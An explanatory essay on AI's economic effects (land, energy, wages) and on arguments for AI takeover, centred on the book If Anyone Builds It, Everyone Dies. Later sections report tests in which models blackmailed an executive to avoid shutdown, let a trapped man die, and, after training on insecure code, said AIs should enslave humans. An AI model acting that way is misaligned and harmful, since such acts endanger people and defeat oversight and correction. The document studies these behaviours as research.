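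The IEA already expects growth to average just over 14% a year up to 2030, and it describes shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips. Money also limits growth. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and such companies can no longer fund data centres from their own balance sheets alone. If building costs per unit of power stayed the same, a 27,000-fold expansion would need annual spending of about ninety times the world economy's current annual output.

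An economy run by human workers is unlikely to grow that much in 65 years. An economy in which AI systems run the mines and factories, and robots build more robots, might, and the AI 2027 scenario includes such an expansion. So the prospect of a covered Earth depends much less on today's data centres than on whether machines learn to build and power more machines with little human help.

Land prices could rise long before then, because data-centre companies can already outbid farmers. *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Paul Krugman, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion. To run entirely on solar power, the campus would need about 20 square kilometres (5,000 acres) of land. If the company paid $50,000 an acre, roughly eight times the average price of American cropland, the land would add only $250 million, or 3%,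 to its costs. Few maize farmers could match that offer. The food supply is protected at present because data centres need so little land in total.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a day's work

Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or sort 100 boxes, while a person can write one report or sort ten boxes. The machine is better at both, but in the time each takes to sort a box, the machine could write one report and the person only a tenth of one. Both sides can therefore gain if the person sorts boxes in exchange for reports. If the person sorts ten boxes and receives five reports, that is four more than an hour of writing would have produced. The machine's owner saves six minutes of machine time, enough to write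 ten reports, and has five left after the exchange.

The gain can be tiny. In the same example, the person's hour saves six minutes of machine time, so nobody will pay more for it than those six minutes cost. As Econlib puts it, the principle "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed". Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) finds that in an economy where computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

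Suppose a machine does a day's work on 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, about what a 250-watt computer uses in eight hours, and the machine itself costs nothing. An employer wouldn't pay a person more than the price of 2 kWh for the same work. A day's food, at 2,400 kilocalories, contains about 2.8 kWh of energy, so the worker couldn't afford enough to eat even if electricity could be turned into food with no loss. Higher electricity prices wouldn't help, because the wage and the cost of this food would rise together.

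Electricity and food are not interchangeable today, because crops get their energy free from the sun. But where a field could hold solar panels, growing food on it means giving up the electricity they would generate. The wage argument is therefore strongest where machines already compete with farms for land. It is weaker once the cost of the machines is included, because chips are expensive and a worker can charge up to the full cost of using a machine instead.

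The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful. He argues that if computing power stays scarce, its owners will use it for whatever earns most and pay people well to do the rest, much as a busy surgeon pays someone else to do the typing. But according to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Smith accepts that full employment could break down if people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. The essay also objects that even if suitable jobs exist, they may change too quickly for people to learn them.

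The long-run version of the argument is in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add to 1, and the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI can do any job, running more copies of it increases L just as more workers would.

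If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, doubling labour alone cuts wages by 24%. If capital doubles too, wages fall by only 7%, because land is then the only input that hasn't doubled. An improvement in technology of just over 7% would cancel that fall. In this model, wages crash if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the stock of factories and roads, or if invention slows down while AI labour keeps growing.

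In earlier centuries, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and those who remained became scarcer. AI removes this limit if it needs less energy than a human for the same work. Barnett thinks wages may well rise for years after AGI, because AI would also speed up invention, but that invention must eventually run into physical limits. He notes that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to end at some point, but it doesn't show when. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

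In Restrepo's less bleak model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but average wages stay above their pre-AGI level because people could always go on producing for one another as they did before. They could do so only if they still had the land and energy they used before, and the crowding-out claim is that they would not.

### Krugman on investment and jobs

Krugman worries about a more immediate problem, the competition for investment. The $8.2 billion campus will employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would typically support more than 10,000 jobs. A dollar spent on data centres therefore creates about 1% as many lasting jobs as a dollar spent in other industries.

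This matters for the whole country only if data centres replace other investment, and Krugman argues that so far they do. The largest cloud companies may spend more than $10 trillion on them by 2032. By his rough calculation, that capital will employ ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects the lower demand for workers to put pressure on wages and shift income to owners of capital, not to leave ten million more people unemployed. In June 2026 he was still sceptical that AI would do workers much harm, but he changed his mind, partly because of the scale of the spending. He says he is following Ricardo, who in 1821 added a chapter to his main work conceding that machinery could harm labourers.

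The ten million is an upper estimate in one respect, because it assumes that every dollar spent on data centres is taken from other investment. Some of the money may come from foreign investors, or from profits that companies would have paid out to shareholders, who might have spent it rather than invested it. The number of jobs lost also depends on which investments disappear. An average as high as $700,000 a worker seems to include housing, and a block of flats employs hardly anyone once it is finished. If data centres mainly displace housing, the country loses fewer jobs than Krugman calculates, but rents go up.

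His argument doesn't require AI to be good at anything, because the capital would already have been spent even if the data centres turned out to be useless. This makes it easier to test than most claims about displacement. It is also a much milder claim, since a mistaken investment boom ends when the investors lose money.

### Property, taxes and new supply

People could still live on dividends, government payments or charity, so Barnett doesn't conclude that they would starve. Landowners would also gain from a bidding war over land. Tenants with no savings are the most exposed, and a government could help them by taxing the value of land, which would raise more money as the machines' owners bid more. Governments can also refuse to sell. Planning law already stops the highest bidder from building on much farmland, and national parks are closed to almost all bidders.

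All of this depends on courts and governments continuing to act for people. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that if something already prevents a very capable AI from taking what people own, comparative advantage gives it a reason to trade with them, which can make them richer. Trade itself doesn't provide that protection, and without it the AI may gain more by seizing people's resources, even when the attempt has only a small chance of success.

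New supply would ease the competition for energy. According to the IEA, data centres don't necessarily raise electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Where capacity is tight, governments can make data centres pay for the power stations and cables they need. Developers are also building their own gas-fired plants, which may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

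In February 2026 Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months (Fortune, 2026). He argued that solar panels are five times as effective in orbit and that power stations on Earth take too long to build. His company SpaceX sells rocket launches, so he has an interest in the prediction. If he is right, machines would need less farmland, although the factories that make the panels and rockets would still be on Earth.

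Local opposition is the clearest sign so far that people won't always let the highest bidder win. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data-centre complex called Project Blue after protests about its water and power use. The developers then pursued the project outside the city limits. Two months later Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area.

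Ireland went further. Data centres used 5% of its metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. When the regulator reopened the grid to them in December 2025, it required new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. A national rule like this can change what companies build, while restrictions by towns mostly push data centres elsewhere. Neither would limit the worldwide total unless many countries did the same, and governments that fear falling behind their rivals in AI have a reason to avoid such limits.

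### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

These protections depend on people being able to make and enforce rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what would happen if superintelligences that cared nothing for people took over. In 2024 he replied to some optimists' claim that such machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't give someone $77 just because he would hardly miss it, and that a superintelligence would likewise need a reason to want to spare Earth's sunlight.

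Yudkowsky argues that trading with the superintelligence wouldn't solve the problem. People would have to offer it goods worth more to it than the sunlight they use, and it could probably make more with that sunlight itself. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides stay alive and keep what they have. Comparative advantage didn't protect horses, or stop European settlers from taking land they wanted more than trade with the people living on it.

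Yudkowsky expects AI companies to build ambitious superintelligences rather than easygoing ones that would stop once they had enough power, because an AI that gives up early is less useful for curing cancer and earns less money. If one company did stop at a lazy AI, he expects another to build a more ambitious one. This is a reasonable prediction about what companies want, but an AI can work hard at the tasks people give it without wanting all the energy of the Sun for itself.

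The argument defeats the claim that size alone would keep people safe. It gives weaker support to the prediction that they would die, because sparing them would take so small a share of a superintelligence's resources. One critic estimates that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little, which could be enough for it to spare them. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that nothing makes human survival a likely choice among all the things a superintelligence might spend energy on. Christiano's side can reply that people are not a random cause, because they built the AI and wrote most of its training data.

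An AI that cared slightly about people might still not protect them. It could care about something other than their welfare, and keep a few specimens or recordings of human minds. It would also have to give up much more to spare Earth at the start, before it has any collectors around the Sun. Its mines, factories and power plants would all be on Earth, and leaving room for eight billion people could slow down everything it wants to do. People would be most in the way during this period, and the one-in-two-billion figure applies only afterwards.

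Barnett disputes a different step, arguing that an AI might do better to trade with people than to take their land or their lives, because they would fight back and fighting uses up resources. Most powerful countries today trade with most weak ones rather than attack them. The strength of this objection depends on how large the AI's advantage is. An AI that needed human workers and could lose a war would be better off keeping the peace, but the threat of resistance would hardly affect its decision if it could win quickly and with few losses, as Yudkowsky expects.

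An AI might also spare people to protect its reputation, since wiping out the species that made it would make it look like a dangerous partner to any other AI it later had to deal with. But if other AIs saw humans as part of the landscape, rather than as a party that could be betrayed, they would have little reason to object.

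## AI that does not care about people: the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight assumes that a superintelligence would care nothing for people. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend this assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5% and Soares "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", arguing that nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk".

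The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers, including those who already feared AI. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended it to general readers but were much less certain of its main claims. Clara Collier also takes superintelligence seriously, but in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, she found the book less coherent than the blog posts Yudkowsky wrote nearly twenty years earlier. A year after publication, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) still called it the best attempt he had seen to explain how AI could wipe people out, but found that explanation weak.

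### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky and Soares make much of their case through parables, so readers have to extract the premises for themselves. One reconstruction is:

1. Unless somebody stops them, AI companies will build a superintelligence using methods like today's.
2. These methods train an AI instead of designing it line by line, so nobody directly chooses its goals.
3. The resulting goals fit the makers' wishes in the situations the AI trained on, but come apart from them once it has new abilities and options.
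4. Almost none of the goals that could arise this way would be best served by a world with living, free people in it.
5. A superintelligence with such a goal would take resources that people need to live, and would remove anyone who might interfere.
6. The first serious failure would be the last, because people could no longer correct it.

Most of the criticism concerns steps 2 to 5, which make up the motive premise. Serious critics dispute the first step less. Peter Wildeford, whose summary of the book appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that chess and Go programs kept improving after they matched the best human players.

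### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs such as language models are "grown, not crafted". Unlike an ordinary program, which consists of instructions that somebody wrote, a language model consists of billions of numbers that start out random. Training software gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions of this procedure, called gradient descent, the model writes well. Engineers choose the texts and the scoring rule, but not the numbers, and they can't yet reliably read a model's goals from them.

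A small experiment shows how training can give an AI the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. *IABIED Book Review* recounts that when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing favoured the intended goal. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure because the AI learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

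Placing the coin at random during training helps a lot, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that understands what retraining would do to it. If it wants to reach the end of the level and expects retraining to make it want coins instead, it has a reason to avoid retraining, because the change would work against its current goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to delight its users and keep them paying. Mink learns to enjoy something that goes along with delighted users, much as people's taste for sugar once went along with eating nourishing food. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Mink's equivalent, its favourite conversation, might be a string of gibberish that no user would ever type. Once powerful enough, Mink would replace its users with puppets that produce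 the gibberish.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never shows why a capable AI must want anything. The reviewer has since added a partial concession, based on a report by Anthropic. Models grading transcripts gave favourable grades about 74% of the time when an unfavourable grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a favourable grade would. That looks like a preference about consequences. But sparing someone punishment is hardly a strange thing to want, so the result is better evidence that AIs want things than that they want strange things.

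### Indifference and paperclips

In this argument, AI is indifferent to people and need not hate them. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison to builders who put a skyscraper where an anthill stands because they want the skyscraper, without any grudge against the ants. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes intelligent birds who feel strongly that a nest must contain a prime number of stones. Humans have nothing against prime numbers, but they never count the stones in their houses because nothing they want depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be no more likely to keep people alive and happy than people are to keep a prime number of stones at home.

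The birds also illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A more intelligent bird would count stones better, and might never doubt that the count matters.

Nick Bostrom made the same point about a machine in 2003 with his paperclip example. An AI turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It bears people no ill will, but they are in the way and their bodies contain atoms it can use. A modest target might not be safe either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain of its count, so it might keep using resources to make more paperclips or to check.

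Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry that engineers can't reliably give an AI any goal, wise or foolish. If they are right, wiser instructions wouldn't solve the problem, though readers could easily conclude that they would from Bostrom's story, in which somebody gives the AI a foolish goal. Yudkowsky and Soares put "anyone" in their title because they think a careful company would fail for the same reason as a careless one.

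### Why different goals need the same means

The argument needs instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek resources and survival, because indifference alone would not lead an AI to kill people. Most people are indifferent to most beetles, for example, and most beetles come to no harm.

A simple case shows where the claim comes from. A robot in a room full of blocks can let an engineer switch it off, which leaves the blocks as they are, or it can stay on and stack them, sort them by colour or paint them. Suppose the robot's goal is a ranking of these four futures, and that every ranking is equally likely. Of the 24 possible rankings, six put leaving the blocks as they are first. In the other 18, or 75%, the robot does best by staying on, although none of these goals mentions survival. If staying on made 99 futures available instead of three, the figure would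 be 99%.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In many decision problems, one choice keeps more outcomes within reach than another. If you take any goal and swap the values it gives to the outcomes in every possible way, the choice that keeps more outcomes within reach is best for at least half of the resulting goals. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly.

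Turner now sharply criticises how people use his theorem. It describes an agent that makes the best possible choices for a given goal, whereas training reinforces whatever behaviour earned rewards, which needn't produce an agent that seeks rewards or plans far ahead. He has written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper because it may mislead people about what trained AIs will do. The 75% in the example with the blocks also depends on treating all rankings as equally likely. If engineers had trained the robot to accept being switched off, rankings with that future at the top might be far more common than one in four.

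The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He assumed, as Bostrom's argument seems to, that an AI's basic desires are random. He found that rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources and self-improvement, and concluded that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews several of the proofs in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. His main complaint is that they fall far short of the conclusion people draw from them, because power may be useful for most goals without an agent pursuing it so far that humanity is permanently disempowered.

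Money works the same way among people. It helps with almost any goal, and most people want more of it, but few rob banks, because they might get caught and because they think robbery is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither reason would restrain a superintelligence, because it could succeed without much risk and wouldn't care about its victims. Their conclusion follows from those two assumptions without any theorem, and the theorems don't show that an AI that cared even moderately about people would harm them. The theorems therefore give little independent support to the argument, which still depends on what training makes an AI care about.

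MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, has suggested that even an AI with the wrong goals might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises, since it could prefer a reliable deal with people to a dangerous rebellion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagrees in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He argues that leaving people in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might build a less cautious one. He also thinks an AI is very unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake, and that it would have no other reason to keep them once it could safely take over. This reply is convincing about an AI that keeps its word only when it benefits from doing so. But he assumes that developers can't train an AI to value honesty, which is the point in dispute.

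### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection is the book's main evidence that training gives a mind goals other than the ones it was selected for. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. In one of the book's stories, two aliens observe early humans and try to predict what humans will want. One expects a species that cares only about reproduction and has sex only to produce children. The other correctly expects a mixture of drives, such as hunger, affection and lust, that had led to reproduction in the past. When people learned what evolution had selected them for, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they used contraception once they had invented it.

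Critics reply that evolution is much clumsier than gradient descent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. The three, who run the AI company Mechanize, think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

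Quintin Pope describes another difference between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that human abilities took off once people could pass on substantial knowledge, because before then almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep what the model learns. Pope therefore doesn't expect a similar leap, unlike some people who fear AI, who think its abilities will leap ahead of its alignment just as humans quickly overtook other animals.

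MacAskill argues that evolution did not select animals for maximising reproduction in new surroundings, whereas developers can test an AI in many unusual situations, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from any desire for power. Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution. He expects that if humans had been bred for friendliness over thousands of generations, most would be friendly.

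*IABIED Book Review* defends the analogy between evolution and AI training by citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. Evolution also has two stages, since genes shape what a brain finds rewarding and the brain then learns from those rewards. Developers, however, can inspect the results and start again within weeks.

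Bensinger answers that the case doesn't depend on evolution. He restates it in three steps: training for success tends to produce many internal drives that add up to success in training, today's models show signs of such drives, and developers suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes. He gives the example of researchers who carefully keep a model on rails that "shatter immediately" when users switch to Portuguese.

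Evolution shows that a powerful process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, and that the gap may stay hidden until those minds have new options. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how large the gap will be when someone is monitoring the selection. The comparison with upbringing also has limits. Unlike a neural network, a child is born with a brain that evolved to learn from other people, although the network does learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Some people raised in strict communities also drop their parents' values when they move to a city. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends giving up the comparison with evolution altogether, because researchers now have direct evidence of how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations. Even poor evidence of that kind is probably better than an analogy.

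### Counting possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". One argument for this is that vastly more possible goals leave people out than include them. If an AI's goal were drawn at random, getting a good one would be as unlikely as winning a lottery.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence of AI doom* (2024). They observed that the same argument would "prove" that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a program sees three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and has to predict the value at x = 3. The line y = x passes through all of them and gives 3. But so does every curve of the form

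y = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the curve gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Infinitely many curves fit the data, and only one of them in this family gives 3. A person who merely counted curves would expect the program to fail. A sensible program answers 3 because it favours simple curves. Large neural networks can represent far more bad solutions than good ones, but in practice they usually find solutions that also work on new data.

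So the number of possible bad goals is little evidence that an AI will have one. The probability of a goal depends on how strongly training favours it, and developers choose the training. Critics of the book also think human values are easy for a language model to pick up, because those values pervade the text it learns from. They point to GPT-4's moral judgements, which mostly agreed with common sense. The usual reply is that an AI can know what people value without valuing it, just as a successful con man can understand his victims very well without caring about them.

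A preference for simplicity doesn't always lead to the intended goal. In CoinRun, "go to the end" may have been simpler to learn than "find the coin", but it was the wrong goal. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book doesn't press his old argument that human values are fragile, because current methods won't get close enough to those values for small errors to matter. He now worries that an AI will get some things roughly right in training, but that the outcome it would rate best is very far from what people hoped for. For instance, an AI that valued signs of happiness might best achieve its goal by manufacturing smiling dolls. This argument is better than the counting argument, but it depends on how far the AI takes its goal and whether its other goals, such as obeying people, restrain it.

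### One try or many

Noticing a badly wrong goal early would limit the harm, but the book argues that engineers can test their methods only "before", while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Those methods have to work "after", when it could do both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has gone.

Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies become safe by trial and error, and that AI will spend a long time between harmless and unstoppable. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. They expect people to see AIs misbehave then and correct them, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when language models became much more controllable. Collier adds that the claim that we have only one try makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from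 below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends the idea of such a leap.

Bensinger denies that the argument needs a sudden leap in AI ability. In the book's story, AI stalls for a while at about human level. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Even so, the general will one day have enough soldiers to win, and his loyalty until then may be a poor guide to what he does afterwards. Bensinger thinks slow progress would be better than fast progress but still disastrous, and compares the two to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one.

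He also warns against relying on smooth progress. Christiano, who did the most to popularise that idea, put the chance that AI would take off abruptly at 30% in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost.

The story of the general shows that gradual progress can't remove the danger of the last step. But a ruler who watched the army grow would have years to find out whether the general was hoarding weapons, appoint rival commanders, or stop sending soldiers. A clever general would hide his plans, so these measures might fail, but they would still make him less likely to succeed than if the army had appeared overnight. Because a car can't be steered in mid-air, the cliff comparison leaves out these chances to intervene.

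MacAskill thinks AIs themselves would be the most useful helpers in aligning AI. People would align an AI slightly weaker than a human, then work with it to align a stronger one, and so on. Bensinger expects this to fail. He argues that an AI too weak to notice that its goals conflict with ours is probably also too weak to solve alignment, while a stronger one might mislead the people it works for, be confidently wrong, or get stuck. He may be right about AIs that have to solve the whole problem at once. But an AI could find flaws in experiments or in another AI's work without being able to design a safe superintelligence, and people can check some of what it finds.

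MacAskill and Bensinger agreed on more than Bensinger first thought. Bensinger had read MacAskill as telling governments to let companies race ahead, but MacAskill replied that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. He put the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate towards the lower end, and said that many measures could each reduce it a little. When Bensinger insisted that the book calls present safety work insufficient, not irrelevant, MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that all safety work would be insufficient, including work done with the help of much better AI.

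### Could evidence refute the argument?

Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence for inspection, but they object that the theory also makes no clear predictions about weaker AIs. In the online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a version of the chatbot Grok that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence to the contrary, because companies trained it to seem friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everybody. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

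The comparison is unfair in one respect. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about people in general, and because poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience of minds that learned to be friendly because it was rewarded, so it is reasonable to treat good behaviour under training as weaker evidence about an AI than it would be about a colleague. But it is still some evidence, and it is unreasonable to dismiss it entirely while counting every instance of bad behaviour as support for the argument.

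Collier makes a similar charge, based on how Yudkowsky's argument has changed. In 2006 he thought programmers would write AI by hand, and he concluded that its values would be alien. He now says they will be alien because AI is grown, not crafted. Since he kept the same conclusion after the technology changed completely, she calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She adds that AI grown from human writing might be *less* alien than the hand-written kind. Bing's chatbot, which the book cites because it tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such hostility towards them was extremely rare.

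Parts of the theory can be tested, however. It implies that AIs will sometimes keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun. The break-outs of summer 2026 count against the critics' claim that trial and error was keeping AI under control. But they involved agents pursuing assigned tasks too ruthlessly, which is different from having alien goals.

In response to the demand for evidence, Bensinger asks those who hope that AI will soon revolutionise alignment research what result would convince them that it isn't working, and whether governments would still have time to act. Critics who rely on trial and error need an answer, because if they postpone the expected success by a year every time it fails to arrive, their position is also unfalsifiable.

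Samuel, who trained in philosophy, found each side persuasive in turn but couldn't weigh them together. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and concludes that the two sides are worldviews, each with its own assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence. This explains why the same chatbot can reassure one reader and frighten another. But a worldview contains separate claims, so someone can accept that nobody understands the inside of a neural network without accepting that everyone will die.

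### The premise that carries the most weight

In a review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus says the thesis depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The book's title is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so five steps of the argument remain. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each step would need a probability of about 99% on average, given that the earlier ones are true. The second step comes close to that, because nobody chooses a model's goals directly today. CoinRun and similar experiments show that the third can happen.

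The argument depends most on its fourth step, that almost none of the resulting goals would leave room for people, and this step has the least support. An AI could have odd goals that its makers never intended and still want people to live, just as humans diverged from what natural selection optimized for but still love their children. Counting possible goals doesn't establish the step, and neither does Mink, which is an invented case. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book's supplement, maintains that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount", which is a very strong claim about a system that learned nearly everything it knows from people. The best argument for it is the one about smiling dolls, that an almost-right goal becomes a terrible one when a powerful enough agent pushes it to the limit, but no one has shown that trained AIs push their goals that far.

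Even a much weaker version of the claim would be alarming. Bensinger points out that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. He is right, and MacAskill's own range of estimates includes odds that bad. Those odds are a reason to treat superintelligence as a grave danger, but the claim in the book's title is much stronger.

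## How AI models have treated people in tests and real incidents

No superintelligence exists to study, but people can observe how today's models act when a task conflicts with someone's safety or property. This evidence bears on the least supported step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the claim that the goals an AI picks up in training would include no concern for people.

An AI might harm someone for at least four reasons. A hostile AI wants people to suffer and would hurt them even if it gained nothing. An indifferent AI gives the harm no weight, so it carries on when it learns that the victim is real. A reckless AI has some objection to hurting people but doesn't check whether it is about to, or explains away the signs. An AI that imitates text does what a character in a similar story would do, and behaves differently if the story changes. One harmful act may fit all four descriptions,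 so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Blackmail and a trapped executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model handles email for a fictional firm that has told it to promote American competitiveness. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

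In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him unless help arrives, and an automatic alert is about to summon it. The model can cancel alerts but is instructed to do so only for false alarms. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the alert, which would leave him to die.

Nobody had told the models to do any of this, though the researchers had deliberately removed every harmless way to reach the goal. When such a way existed, models generally preferred it, but without one they "chose harm over failure". In versions of the story where nobody threatened to replace them and the firm's plans didn't conflict with their goal, models almost never did harm. That rules out hostility as the main explanation, since a hostile model would do harm even without a threat or a conflict. Taken at face value, the behaviour best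 fits indifference, or at least a concern for the executive's life too weak to outweigh the goal.

Later work at Anthropic gave reasons not to take the blackmail at face value. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models resorted to it. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no practice using software tools. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar role falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, and treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as attributing the behaviour to internet text about evil AIs that want to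 preserve themselves.

If models blackmail people because they are imitating AIs in their training text, training them on different text should change their behaviour, and it did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with invented stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This supports imitation as a large part of the explanation, though 19% is still a high rate. Blackmail would also harm a real executive whether or not the AI was imitating a character. The cause matters more for predicting whether developers can fix the behaviour. They may be able to correct a bad role with better examples, while an AI with a settled goal of its own might resist correction.

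### Hostile answers after training on bad code

The clearest examples of hostile language come from a model whose additional training had nothing to do with people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it open questions about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans.

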